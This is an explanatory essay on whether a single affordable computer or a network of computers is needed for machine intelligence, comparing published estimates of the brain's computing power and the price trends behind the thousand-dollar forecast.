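# Is One Affordable Computer Enough for Machine Intelligence, or Is a Network Needed?

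## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Forecasts of machine intelligence have often started from hardware. A brain is a physical object that does a finite amount of work each second, so a fast enough computer should be able to do as much, and computing has been getting cheaper for about a century. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted from these two observations that a computer costing about $1,000 would match the human brain around the 2020s. Other writers have expected intelligence to come from many connected computers, either because they doubt that one machine will be powerful enough or because they regard intelligence as something groups produce.

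"Intelligence" in this debate usually means artificial general intelligence (AGI). Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) define AGI in *Distributional AGI Safety* as a general-purpose system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. How much hardware AGI needs affects who could own it and who could supervise it. Byrnes (2023) pointed out in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that regulation and monitoring are more likely to control AGI if it needs thousands of high-end chips than if it can run on one gaming computer.

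### Two rival claims

The first claim is that one affordable computer with the brain's computing power is enough. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, chose a price of $1,000 because a machine with human-like performance makes economic sense only when it costs less than a human. Byrnes gave a 75% probability that one high-end gaming PC of January 2023 could run, at human speed, an AGI able to do science at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann. His estimate assumes that somebody already knows how to build the program and has spent a few years making it efficient.

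The claim uses the brain as an example of enough computing power for intelligence. Joe Carlsmith, in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, compared this reasoning to planning a bridge. If the only bridge you know of contains 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 are enough for such a bridge, but not whether half as many would do. Similarly, a sound estimate of the brain's computing power gives an amount that is enough with the right software, but doesn't establish the minimum.

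The rival claim is that intelligence needs many connected parts. The most ambitious version is in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* by Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), which argues that human intelligence is already collective. People think with a language, a body of knowledge and institutions that no individual made. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their economic effect, and on this view the accounting system was more intelligent than he was. A machine that matched one brain would therefore match only a fragment of what people call human intelligence. *Holos* (2026), which describes a large system of cooperating AI programs, similarly suggests that AGI may be a property of a whole "intelligent ecosystem". Tomašev and colleagues argue on economic grounds that the most powerful model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will send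 each task to a cheaper specialist, and general ability may first appear in the network of specialists.

The first claim is that one cheap computer is sufficient for AGI, and the strong form of the second is that a network is necessary. One cheap computer running an AGI would refute the strong network claim. If a network reached AGI first, the single-machine claim could still be true, because a cheaper way might exist. Much of the recent writing on networks makes only the weaker prediction that they will reach AGI sooner or at lower cost, and Tomašev and colleagues say only that AGI "may" emerge in this way.

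### Running, training and discovering

A computer can be powerful enough for running an AI program but far too weak for training or discovering one. Running a program means using it once it exists. A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, and running it means computing an answer to a question from those numbers. Training is the earlier computation that sets the parameters from data. Discovering is the research that finds out what kind of program to train and how, including every attempt that fails.

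Training a program takes more computation than running it because training involves running it many times. Carlsmith's example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing about five million games. A single game against a human opponent takes a tiny fraction of that computation. Moravec, the best-known advocate of the cheap machine, had included the same difference in his forecast, calling it "decoupling training from use". Large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything that fits in a robot, would do the learning, and the manufacturer would then copy the results into many cheap robots.

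The sources disagree about how much computing power is needed to discover how to build machine intelligence. The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected "lots of false starts and experimentation", and concluded that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. In reply to a similar argument, Byrnes said that people do far more experiments on small computers than on giant ones, so a start-up or a university group might find the decisive method with the equipment it has. Both could be partly right, since a thousand modest experiments can use as much computing as one enormous one.

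Someone can therefore consistently believe that a gaming PC will run an AGI, that only a warehouse of chips can train it, and that finding the method will take laboratories all over the world. Many apparent disagreements about "the hardware needed for AI" are between people thinking of different items on that list.

### Speed, memory, bandwidth and latency

Moravec measured speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is a very basic step. Moravec's example in *Rise of the Robots* is adding two ten-digit numbers. A $1,600 Apple laptop from 1999 carried out more than 500 million such steps a second. Moravec estimated that people doing deliberate calculation carry out less than one a second.

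AI researchers now usually count floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are additions, subtractions, multiplications or divisions of numbers in a format like scientific notation. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second. The Nvidia RTX 4090, the gaming graphics card in Byrnes's estimate, performs at best about 83 trillion per second. A person doing one sum every second would need about 2.6 million years to match one second of the card's work. A commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that the card reaches such speeds only when it multiplies large, densely filled tables of numbers, whereas the brain's signals are sparse.

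Memory limits how much program and data a computer can keep at hand. One gigabyte, a billion bytes, holds the text of roughly a thousand long novels. Speed cannot make up for a serious lack of memory. Byrnes remarked that a 1982 computer chip able to address 16 megabytes could not hold more than 16 megabytes of knowledge, no matter how clever the programmer was.

Moravec divided a computer's memory by its speed to get roughly the time the machine takes to go through its memory once. At one megabyte per MIPS, this takes one second. The first Macintosh, with half a MIPS and an eighth of a megabyte, needed a quarter of a second and felt fast. A later model had the same speed but four megabytes, so it needed eight seconds, and Moravec called it intolerably slow.

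The modern form of this limit is memory bandwidth, the amount of data per second that a processor can read from its memory. A card with 24 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 1,000 gigabytes a second can read its whole memory about forty times a second. If a language model fills that memory and the card must read every parameter to produce each fragment of a word, it can produce at most about forty fragments a second for one user, no matter how fast it does arithmetic.

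Latency is the delay before data sent from one place arrives at another. A van full of hard disks has high bandwidth but also high latency, while a telephone line has low bandwidth and low latency. A signal in optical fibre takes around 30 thousandths of a second to travel between London and New York, which nobody on a call would notice. But if the RTX 4090 has to wait for that signal before it can continue, it loses time in which it could have done more than two trillion operations.

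### Why one computer can do the work of many, slowly

A result from the mathematician Alan Turing limits what this dispute can be about. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described digital computers as machines that jump from one definite state to another, with the present state and the input determining the next state. Anyone who has the rules for such a machine can work out what it will do, and so can a digital computer. With enough storage and the right program, one computer can therefore imitate any other. Turing concluded that "considerations of speed apart, it is unnecessary to design various new machines" for different computations.

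A network of computers is also a machine of this kind. Its state is the contents of all the memories plus the messages in transit. A single computer can imitate the network by setting aside part of its memory for each member and keeping a list of undelivered messages. It runs one step of each member's program in turn, delivers any messages that are due, and then starts the next round. Every member gets exactly the results it would have reached on the real network. If the real network's timing varies by chance, the single computer can choose the delays at random.

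A single computer needs a lot of memory to imitate a network, but not an absurd amount. Turing noted that when two machines are joined, their numbers of possible states multiply, but the storage needed to record their joint state is only the sum of what each needs. Imitating a thousand computers therefore takes the memory of a thousand computers, and at least a thousand times as long if the single processor is no faster than theirs.

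Imitation itself takes extra computing resources. Moravec estimated that a general-purpose machine may use ten or more times the resources of a machine specialised for the task. How exact the copy has to be can matter more than the speed of the machine. Byrnes mentions a programmer who wanted to copy the 1990 Super Nintendo games console perfectly in software, and who struggled to make the copy keep up with the original on a PC with a clock a thousand times faster. Rougher imitations, good enough to play the games, had run on ordinary PCs in the 1990s.

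Turing's argument holds only if the imitating computer receives the same input as what it imitates, which favours networks. Computers spread over the world take in camera pictures, company records and conversations that an isolated machine does not receive. An internet connection can supply some of this input, but a machine running a thousand times too slowly cannot keep up with events.

Arguments that a single model is inadequate do not contradict Turing either. In *Position*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for systems of AI agents and derive limits on how well one all-purpose model can be optimised. An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. If their derivations are right, a collection of specialised agents is the better design, but one computer with enough memory could still run them all by switching between them. The two camps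 therefore disagree about speed, memory, cost and access to data.

Vinge allowed for the "far-fetched possibility" of a human-equivalent mind on hardware weaker than the brain, if one accepted a being "who was literally slow". He referred readers to his novella *True Names*, in which a program that cannot keep up a human personality in real time communicates only by text and after long delays.

Suppose a computer has the right program and enough memory, but runs a thousand times slower than a person thinks. It would take almost three hours to give a reply that a person would give in ten seconds, and nearly three years to do a day's thinking. It might still prove a theorem worth waiting for, but it could not drive a car. It also could not learn as a child does, because the experience of an eighteen-year childhood would take it 18,000 years, so it would have to get its knowledge from faster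 machines. A smaller slowdown would be much less limiting. Byrnes gave an 85% probability that one high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 will be able to run an AGI at a fifth of human speed or better, which means it would do a day's thinking in five days at most.

### Where one machine ends

It is not always clear what counts as one computer. According to *Why you should forget about hardware and focus on the code*, a post on the forum of the AI company Numenta, a single Nvidia graphics chip, the GH100, has 18,432 small processing units. The same post describes 256 such chips sharing 20.5 terabytes of memory, with slower links between the boards than on them. The supercomputers that Moravec treated as single machines in 1998 contained thousands or tens of thousands of microprocessors. He also planned a small test robot whose intelligence would come from two computers, a laptop on board and a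 desktop machine connected to it by radio. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* considers training one model across data centres in several regions of the United States, provided that the links between them carry enough data.

The brain is a network too. Carlsmith estimates that it has roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion to a quadrillion connections, and thinks a typical neuron fires only about once a second or less. A computer chip goes through billions of clock cycles in that second. Slow signals seem to be a problem even over the short distances inside the brain. Byrnes suspects that the whole cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, is largely a workaround for them. The brain therefore shows that many slow parts can produce intelligence when they are within centimetres of each other and have trillions of connections. This is much more like a room full of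 tightly linked chips than home computers connected over the internet.

Several agents can run on one computer, and one model can be spread over hundreds. Evans and colleagues report that some reasoning models, while working on a hard problem, produce what amounts to a debate between different points of view, a "society of thought" inside a single model. So evidence that having many points of view helps is not evidence that using many computers helps.

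Computers count as one cluster if their links are fast enough for them to work as a unit, and as a network if they must often wait for each other's messages. Vinge touched on a similar test when he speculated that minds might one day distinguish self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Single affordable machine | One computer that a private person can buy, put at about $1,000 in the original forecasts |
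| Cluster | Many computers in one place, joined by very fast links and used as one machine |
| Networked system | Several separate computers that exchange data while working on a common task, in one building or across the internet |
| Decentralised training | Training one model on computers in different places, over ordinary or long-distance links |
| Brain-scale computing power | The operations per second a computer would need to do what a human brain does; estimates differ by orders of magnitude |
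| Price-performance | The computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys |
| Open-weight model | A model whose developer has published its parameters, so that anyone with enough hardware can run it |

A cluster is technically one machine, but it is not affordable, so evidence that a cluster can do something does not support the thousand-dollar claim. The word "affordable" is also imprecise. A PC built around an RTX 4090 costs well over $1,000, and prices do not always fall. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reported that graphics cards had become 35% more expensive in three months.

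## How the brain's computing power is estimated

Engineers cannot measure the brain's speed as they would a graphics card's, because a brain does not execute instructions or multiply numbers in any way they could count. Researchers infer every published figure from something they can measure, such as the volume of a piece of nerve tissue or the energy the brain uses. The estimates range from about 10¹² operations per second (a trillion, or a one followed by twelve zeros) to more than 10³⁰ (a million trillion trillion). Each step up in the exponent, called an "order of magnitude", multiplies the figure by ten.

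### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec began with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand it better than most of the nervous system, and roboticists had already written programs that do similar work. The retina has about 100 million neurons and sends its results to the brain through the optic nerve, a cable of about a million fibres. Each fibre covers one small patch of the image and signals differences in brightness, either between neighbouring points or between one moment and the next. Moravec counted each signal as one detection of an edge or a movement, and calculated as follows:

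- A million detections, at 100 computer instructions each, take 100 million instructions per image.
- The retina processes about ten images a second, so matching it takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS, which is 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec based the figure of 100 instructions on his own experience with robot vision, and it has held up fairly well. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts on such estimates. One of them, Barak Pearlmutter, expected Moravec's robot-vision figures to be accurate.

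The multiplier of 100,000 is less reliable. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which gives a volume of at most 0.05 cubic centimetres. A brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is at least 30,000 times as large. But Carlsmith also cites measurements by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar that give the retina a volume of about 0.4 cubic centimetres. At that volume, the brain is less than 4,000 times as large, and Moravec's method gives about 4 × 10¹² instructions a second, a twenty-fifth of his published result.

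The retina also does more than detect edges and movement. It anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to arrive, adapts to changing light and suppresses vision while the eye jumps. Researchers have since trained neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units, to predict how the cells that feed the optic nerve respond to natural scenes. Carlsmith estimates that a network Maheswaranathan and colleagues built in 2019 from salamander data needs about 10 million FLOP/s per cell, and that one Batty and colleagues built in 2017 from primate data needs about 100 million. Moravec had allowed 1,000 instructions per second for each cell. Scaling these networks up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

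But the retina networks may well use more computation than necessary. The salamander network would use about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict the responses of 2,500 cells to a black-and-white image of 50 by 50 pixels. A program that recognises objects in much larger colour images ten times a second uses about half as much computation, and presumably has to find edges in the process. Partly for this reason, Carlsmith treated the networks as only weak evidence for a higher figure.

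### Deep Blue as a check

Moravec tested his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined moves on special chips. A general-purpose computer would need about 3 million MIPS to match its speed, which is one-thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to the strange problems of chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth. If so, the near-equality of Kasparov and Deep Blue fits the estimate.

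This check is weak evidence because nobody has measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess. An efficiency of one-third would put the brain at 9 million MIPS, and one of a three-thousandth would put it at 9 billion. The main reason to prefer one-thirtieth is that it agrees with the estimate based on the retina. If Deep Blue had needed far more than 100 million MIPS to match Kasparov, Moravec would have had to explain the discrepancy, but the comparison tests his estimate little beyond that.

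The 3 million MIPS figure also depends on one way of playing chess. A more efficient program would need less computing power, which would lower the estimate without any new knowledge about brains. Carlsmith gives a similar example from mental arithmetic. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in your head uses a great many neurons, but a computer does it in one operation. Recognising objects is a fairer test than chess or multiplication, since animals have had to spot food and predators throughout their evolution.

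### Volume or neurons?

In March 1998, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected to the retina calculation because he doubted that the retina could represent the rest of the brain. The retina is flat because it has to catch an image, and evolution has tuned it for a narrow set of tasks. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that may do more computing in the same space. *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* includes Sandberg's comments and Moravec's replies, along with comments by the economist Robin Hanson (1998).

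Sandberg also thought it wrong to compare volumes of tissue with such different structures, so he compared numbers of neurons instead. He wrote that the brain has 10¹¹ to 10¹² neurons and the retina has 10⁸, which makes the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large by this measure. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but this looks like a slip. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 1 to 10 million MIPS, so by his argument Moravec's figure is ten to a hundred times too large. Later counts found about 86 billion neurons in the brain, which puts the estimate at the bottom of that range.

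Sandberg's own estimate was 10¹⁰ MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's. The cortex has about 30 billion neurons, apparently arranged in columns of around 100, which makes roughly 10⁸ columns. If each column connects to about 1% of the others, there are 10¹⁴ links between columns. Sandberg assumed that each link carries 100 spikes (the brief electrical pulses that neurons send when they fire) a second. That would be far too many for an average neuron, but a column of 100 neurons that each fire once a second produces about that number. The total is 10¹⁶ spikes a second, or 10¹⁰ MIPS at one instruction per spike, which he considered reasonable for dedicated hardware.

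Moravec replied that volume is a much better guide to computing power than neuron number. Two small neurons require the same energy and materials as one twice the size, and evolution can produce either just as easily, so he expected it to maximize the computation in each unit of volume. A single neuron with ten thousand synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each.

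He agreed that the retina is atypical, but did not know whether this made his estimate too high or too low. It would be too high if the retina computes more per unit of volume than average brain tissue, which it may do because vision matters so much. But the need to stay transparent may have limited the retina's computing power, in which case the estimate would be too low. He was not impressed by spike counts, because the same amount of switching can produce very different amounts of useful computation, and he thought what mattered was the result, "not the fuss in doing it".

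Carlsmith scaled Moravec's figure for the retina up to the whole brain using several measures. Scaling by number of neurons gives 10¹² to 10¹³ operations a second, by energy use about 4 × 10¹², and by number of synapses 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. The choice of measure alone can therefore change the estimate a thousandfold.

### Counting signals at synapses

Most published estimates multiply the number of synapses in the brain by how often a signal reaches each one and how much arithmetic it takes to reproduce the signal's effect, rather than starting from the retina. Kurzweil's best-known figures come from this method. In 1999 he assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) lists this figure for him. In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005) he put the requirement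 at 10¹⁶ for "a functional equivalent to all the regions of the brain", and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by around 2020.

Foresight Institute's *HEPP* reaches Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ by openly rounding down. Up to 10¹¹ neurons, each with up to 10⁴ connections and firing up to 100 times a second, give 10¹⁷. The essay lowers this to 10¹⁶ because these inputs are upper limits and the brain does not run at full capacity. It also attributes a figure of only 10¹¹ to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, because he considered existing computers fast enough.

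Kurzweil has also published lower figures, which he got by scaling up from parts of the brain, as Moravec did. In his 2005 book, he estimated 10¹⁴ calculations a second for the whole brain from a program by Lloyd Watts that works out where sounds come from. He also estimated 10¹⁵ from a University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which used about 10⁸ calculations a second, or 10,000 per neuron. In 2012 he treated the cortex as a vast collection of "pattern recognisers" that each need about 300,000 calculations a second, and again estimated 10¹⁴. But he had allowed as much as 10¹⁹ for a copy of an individual personality. Carlsmith, who collected these figures, found it unclear exactly what Kurzweil and Moravec meant by a computer equal to the brain.

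The most doubtful number in the older counts is the firing rate. Several use a rate of about 100 spikes per neuron per second. Individual neurons can fire that fast, but the brain doesn't have enough energy to sustain that rate as an average. Peter Lennie calculated from the energy used by each spike that even an average of 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith therefore assumed an average of 0.1 to 1. Replacing the 200 calculations per second in Kurzweil's 1999 estimate with one signal per second lowers his total from 2 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁴, which is Moravec's figure. The match is partly luck, since both calculations use very round numbers, but it shows that much of the gap between the two estimates came from the assumed firing rate.

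If the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, Carlsmith's firing rates imply that they receive 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second in total. In the simplest model, each signal raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which is the synapse's strength. A computer can reproduce this with one addition, which is one FLOP. A more detailed model includes how the effect builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP per signal for this. Carlsmith took 100 FLOP per signal as a generous upper limit, and so estimated a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

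A model must also work out when each neuron fires. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the flow of charged atoms through the neuron's membrane, takes about 1,200 FLOP to simulate a thousandth of a second. Izhikevich's simpler model takes 13, and *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) suggests that this simpler model may be enough to get the right behaviour. For 100 billion neurons, Carlsmith's estimate for firing ranges from 10¹³ FLOP/s with the simplest artificial neurons to 10¹⁷ with the Hodgkin–Huxley model and very short time steps. Learning adds at most a similar amount. He expected slower or rarer processes, such as chemical signals that diffuse through the tissue, to add little. The total is still roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, because adding three estimates of similar size gives at most three times the largest.

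This range could be too low. Carlsmith counts computation only when a signal reaches a synapse. A program that updated every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a signal had arrived, would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. Individual neurons may also be more complicated than the models assume. Carlsmith cites work by Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) that implies about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron. If all 100 billion neurons needed as much, the brain would need about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

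The estimate could also be much too high. Large groups of neurons often seem to represent the same few quantities, possibly because single neurons are unreliable, and a computer would not need the extra copies. Carlsmith uses the Nvidia V100, a chip with 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second, to show how counting parts can mislead. Someone who did not know how the chip worked and assumed one FLOP per transistor per tick would estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times its actual performance of about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

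Nobody knows whether synapses are more like transistors or more like the arithmetic units built from transistors. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor that they could observe in every detail. They found interesting patterns but could not usefully explain how the chip processed information. On balance, Carlsmith found the reasons for a lower figure more persuasive than those for a higher one.

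### Working programs, energy and communication

Another kind of estimate starts from programs that already do part of the brain's job. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do. It uses a billion FLOP per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten images a second. Scaling this up to a whole brain requires estimating what share of the visual cortex does the same job, and how much bigger the network would have to be to equal human vision in other respects, such as coping with unfamiliar photographs. Carlsmith tried several combinations of these inputs, which he called "very made-up", and got results from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

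Eric Drexler, an engineer, made similar comparisons in 2019. He matched a speech-recognition system that used 10⁹ FLOP/s with at least a thousandth of the brain, which implied 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. His comparison with a translation system implied 10¹³. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a collection of such estimates, includes his conclusion that machines with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s exceed the brain's basic functional capacity. His comparisons have the same weakness as the one with EfficientNet, because a program may equal people on a test and still do only a small part of what the matching brain tissue does.

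Physics sets an upper limit based on the brain's energy use. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. An ordinary operation on 8-bit numbers erases at least eight bits, so a conventional computer with the brain's energy supply and temperature could perform at most about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

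Matching the brain could in theory take more computing power than this limit, because the brain's operations need not resemble FLOP and a computer can in theory do long calculations while erasing very few bits. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted still expected the true requirement to be well below the limit. Their better argument is that the brain uses far more energy than the physical minimum. One spike in the cortex releases more than ten billion times the heat that erasing a bit requires.

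Other energy arguments start from the energy a nerve signal uses. Ralph Merkle calculated in 1989 that carrying a signal from one gap in a nerve fibre's insulation to the next takes 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. Ten watts would power 2 × 10¹⁵ of these steps a second, which he took to be about the number of operations at synapses. Sandberg, who describes this calculation, also considers a neuron model in which each spike destroys about one bit of information. At one spike per neuron per second, the whole brain would lose only 10¹¹ bits a second, far below the physical limit of 7 × 10²¹. Measuring a brain's energy use evidently does not show how much of its activity another machine would have to repeat.

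Energy arguments can also mislead in the opposite direction. The physicist Lawrence Krauss wrote in 2015 that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, about half of all the power humanity uses. Sandberg worked backwards from the typical efficiency of computers and found that this high figure must have come from assuming that the brain performs about 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, more than almost anybody else had estimated.

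A fourth approach measures how fast the brain moves information. Computer scientists rate some machines in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of connections in a large network that the machine can follow each second. According to Carlsmith, AI Impacts estimated the brain at between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. A few computers it examined performed about 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. If brains have the same ratio of communication to calculation, the estimate corresponds to 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But the brain has trillions of short, direct connections, so it may well be better at communicating than at calculating, in which case the FLOP/s figure would be too high. Carlsmith included this method mainly to encourage further work and did not check the estimates.

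He relied most on the synapse counts. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is "more likely than not" enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. He acknowledged that these were one philosopher's degrees of confidence, and he suspected that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards low figures. His estimates also assume a machine with enough memory and bandwidth to keep its processors busy. For comparison, the RTX 4090 gaming card reaches at most about a twelfth of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

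That estimate is in FLOP/s, while Moravec's 10¹⁴ is in instructions per second. Sandberg and Bostrom found that the ratio between the two units varies at least a hundredfold across computers, so a tenfold difference between the estimates means very little.

### Matching the brain or copying it

Moravec's figure works out to 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He admitted that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He had in mind efficient programs that do the combined work of about a thousand neurons at a time without simulating individual neurons.

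Imitating the brain's neurons can take far more computation than doing the same task directly. In Sandberg's example, sorting a list of a thousand items takes a computer microseconds and a person about an hour. A computer that sorted the list by imitating the person's neurons would have to simulate about an hour of brain activity.

Some researchers want to imitate the neurons through whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain in detail and running a model of it that behaves as the original would. Sandberg and Bostrom define a simulation as a model that reproduces a system's outward results, and an emulation as one that also reproduces the internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses the same distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style,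 but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would either find the memory or report that it was missing.

Emulating a brain would require understanding only how its small parts respond to each other, not how the brain produces intelligence, but it would take far more computation. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much by multiplying the number of parts by the FLOP needed to update each part and by the number of updates per second. Modeling groups of neurons joined by 10¹³ connections takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s if each connection is updated a hundred times a second at one FLOP per update. Modeling individual spiking neurons takes 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, although Carlsmith noticed that their inputs for this level seem to multiply to 10¹⁹. Modeling the electrical state of every small section of every neuron takes 10²².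 Adding the chemistry inside the cells raises the figure to 10²⁵, and tracking how protein complexes are distributed raises it to 10³⁰. Modeling every molecule would take 10⁴³.

Nobody knows which of these levels is enough. In an informal poll at the 2007 Oxford workshop behind the roadmap, most participants chose a level somewhere between spiking neurons and cell chemistry, which would take 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. They were not a random sample of neuroscientists, but their answers show how far emulation is from Moravec's project. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a convincing virtual world for the emulated person would take several hundred trillion FLOP/s. They considered this a minuscule part of the total, while Moravec thought the entire mind would need less than that.

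Early simulations ran far slower than the brain. In 2005, Izhikevich simulated a network with 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on a cluster with 27 processors, and one second of brain activity took about 50 days to simulate. He did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synapses, so the program regenerated the network's wiring at every step.

Zanichelli and colleagues report that one graphics processor can now simulate an insect's whole nervous system, and that large clusters have run simplified models approaching the size of a human brain. Memory capacity and the speed of the links between processors now limit simulations of mammal-sized brains more than processing power does. An estimate in FLOP/s covers only processing power, so it leaves out the hardware requirements that are hardest to meet.

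Estimates of the brain's computing power don't account for the shortage of data about how brains work. No method can yet record every spike from nearly all of any animal's neurons at once, and researchers disagree about whether a faithful model must include, for example, the brain's non-neuronal cells. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Models now reproduce some of its behaviour, but Carlsmith found in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like a real one across a wide range of situations. Lack of computing power is unlikely to be the main obstacle to simulating so few neurons.

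The thousand-dollar forecast does not depend on brain emulation. A machine that does a scientist's job has to match the scientist's results, but it can use any method to do so. The high estimates of the computing power needed for emulation would count against the forecast only if copying a brain were the only workable way to build such a machine.

| Estimate | Operations per second | What it assumes |
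|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | The retina is typical, computing power grows with tissue volume, and efficient programs can replace neurons |
| Moravec's retina figure, scaled by neuron number | 10¹² to 10¹³ | Each neuron in the brain does as much as one in the retina |
| Sandberg, 1998, in the exchange with Hanson | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁴ links between cortical columns, 100 spikes a second on each, one instruction per spike |
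| Merkle, 1989 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | Ten watts pay for signals along nerve fibres, and each step counts as an operation |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁴ connections, each performing 200 calculations a second |
| Kurzweil in Forbes, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | A functional equivalent of every brain region is enough |
| Kurzweil's estimates from parts of the brain, 2005 and 2012 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | Models of hearing, the cerebellum or the cortex scale up to the whole brain |
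| Drexler, 2019 | 10¹⁵ is more than enough | Programs for speech and translation match known shares of the brain |
| Carlsmith, synapse counts | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 0.1 to 1 spikes per neuron per second, 1 to 100 FLOP per signal |
| Carlsmith, image recognition | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | Guesses about how much of the visual cortex such a program replaces |
| AI Impacts, communication | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | Brains balance communication and calculation as computers do |
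| Landauer limit | At most about 10²¹ | The brain's work costs no more FLOP than the bits it erases would allow |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | Averages over groups of neurons are detailed enough |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | Individual neurons and synapses matter, but their chemistry does not |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, protein complexes | 10³⁰ | The model must track where protein complexes are inside each cell |

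## The price trend behind the thousand-dollar forecast

Forecasting when computers will match the brain requires a price and a rate of progress as well as an estimate of the brain's computing power. Moravec set the price at $1,000 and took the rate from the history of computing since 1900. Prices and chip speeds in 2026 are a good test of both.

### Why $1,000?

In 1998 the largest supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars and had, by Moravec's estimate, a few per cent of the brain's power. He expected their successors to exceed the brain's power within a decade, but doubted that anyone would use them to imitate people. Scientists needed them for physical simulations that no cheaper machine could do, and he saw little reason to use a $20 million machine to develop one artificial human when millions of real ones were available at low cost. A human-like machine would have to be cheaper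 than a person, and he suggested a price of about $1,000 for its "brain".

Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, objected that a far more expensive machine would already pay for itself. A $1,000 computer that works 40 hours a week for three years runs for 6,240 hours at 16 cents an hour, and a worker's time is worth several hundred times as much. If the machine replaced someone who earns $50 an hour, it would earn $312,000 over those hours, before the cost of electricity and repairs, and more than $1 million if it ran almost without a break for the three years. Grace therefore expected somebody to build an AI by the time the hardware cost $1 million at the latest.

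Raising the acceptable price a thousandfold brings the date forward by the time it takes prices to fall a thousandfold. Grace assumed that prices fall tenfold every four years, which makes the difference about twelve years. The research group Epoch AI measured a slower trend for graphics cards, with a tenfold fall taking about eight years, which makes the difference almost twenty-five years.

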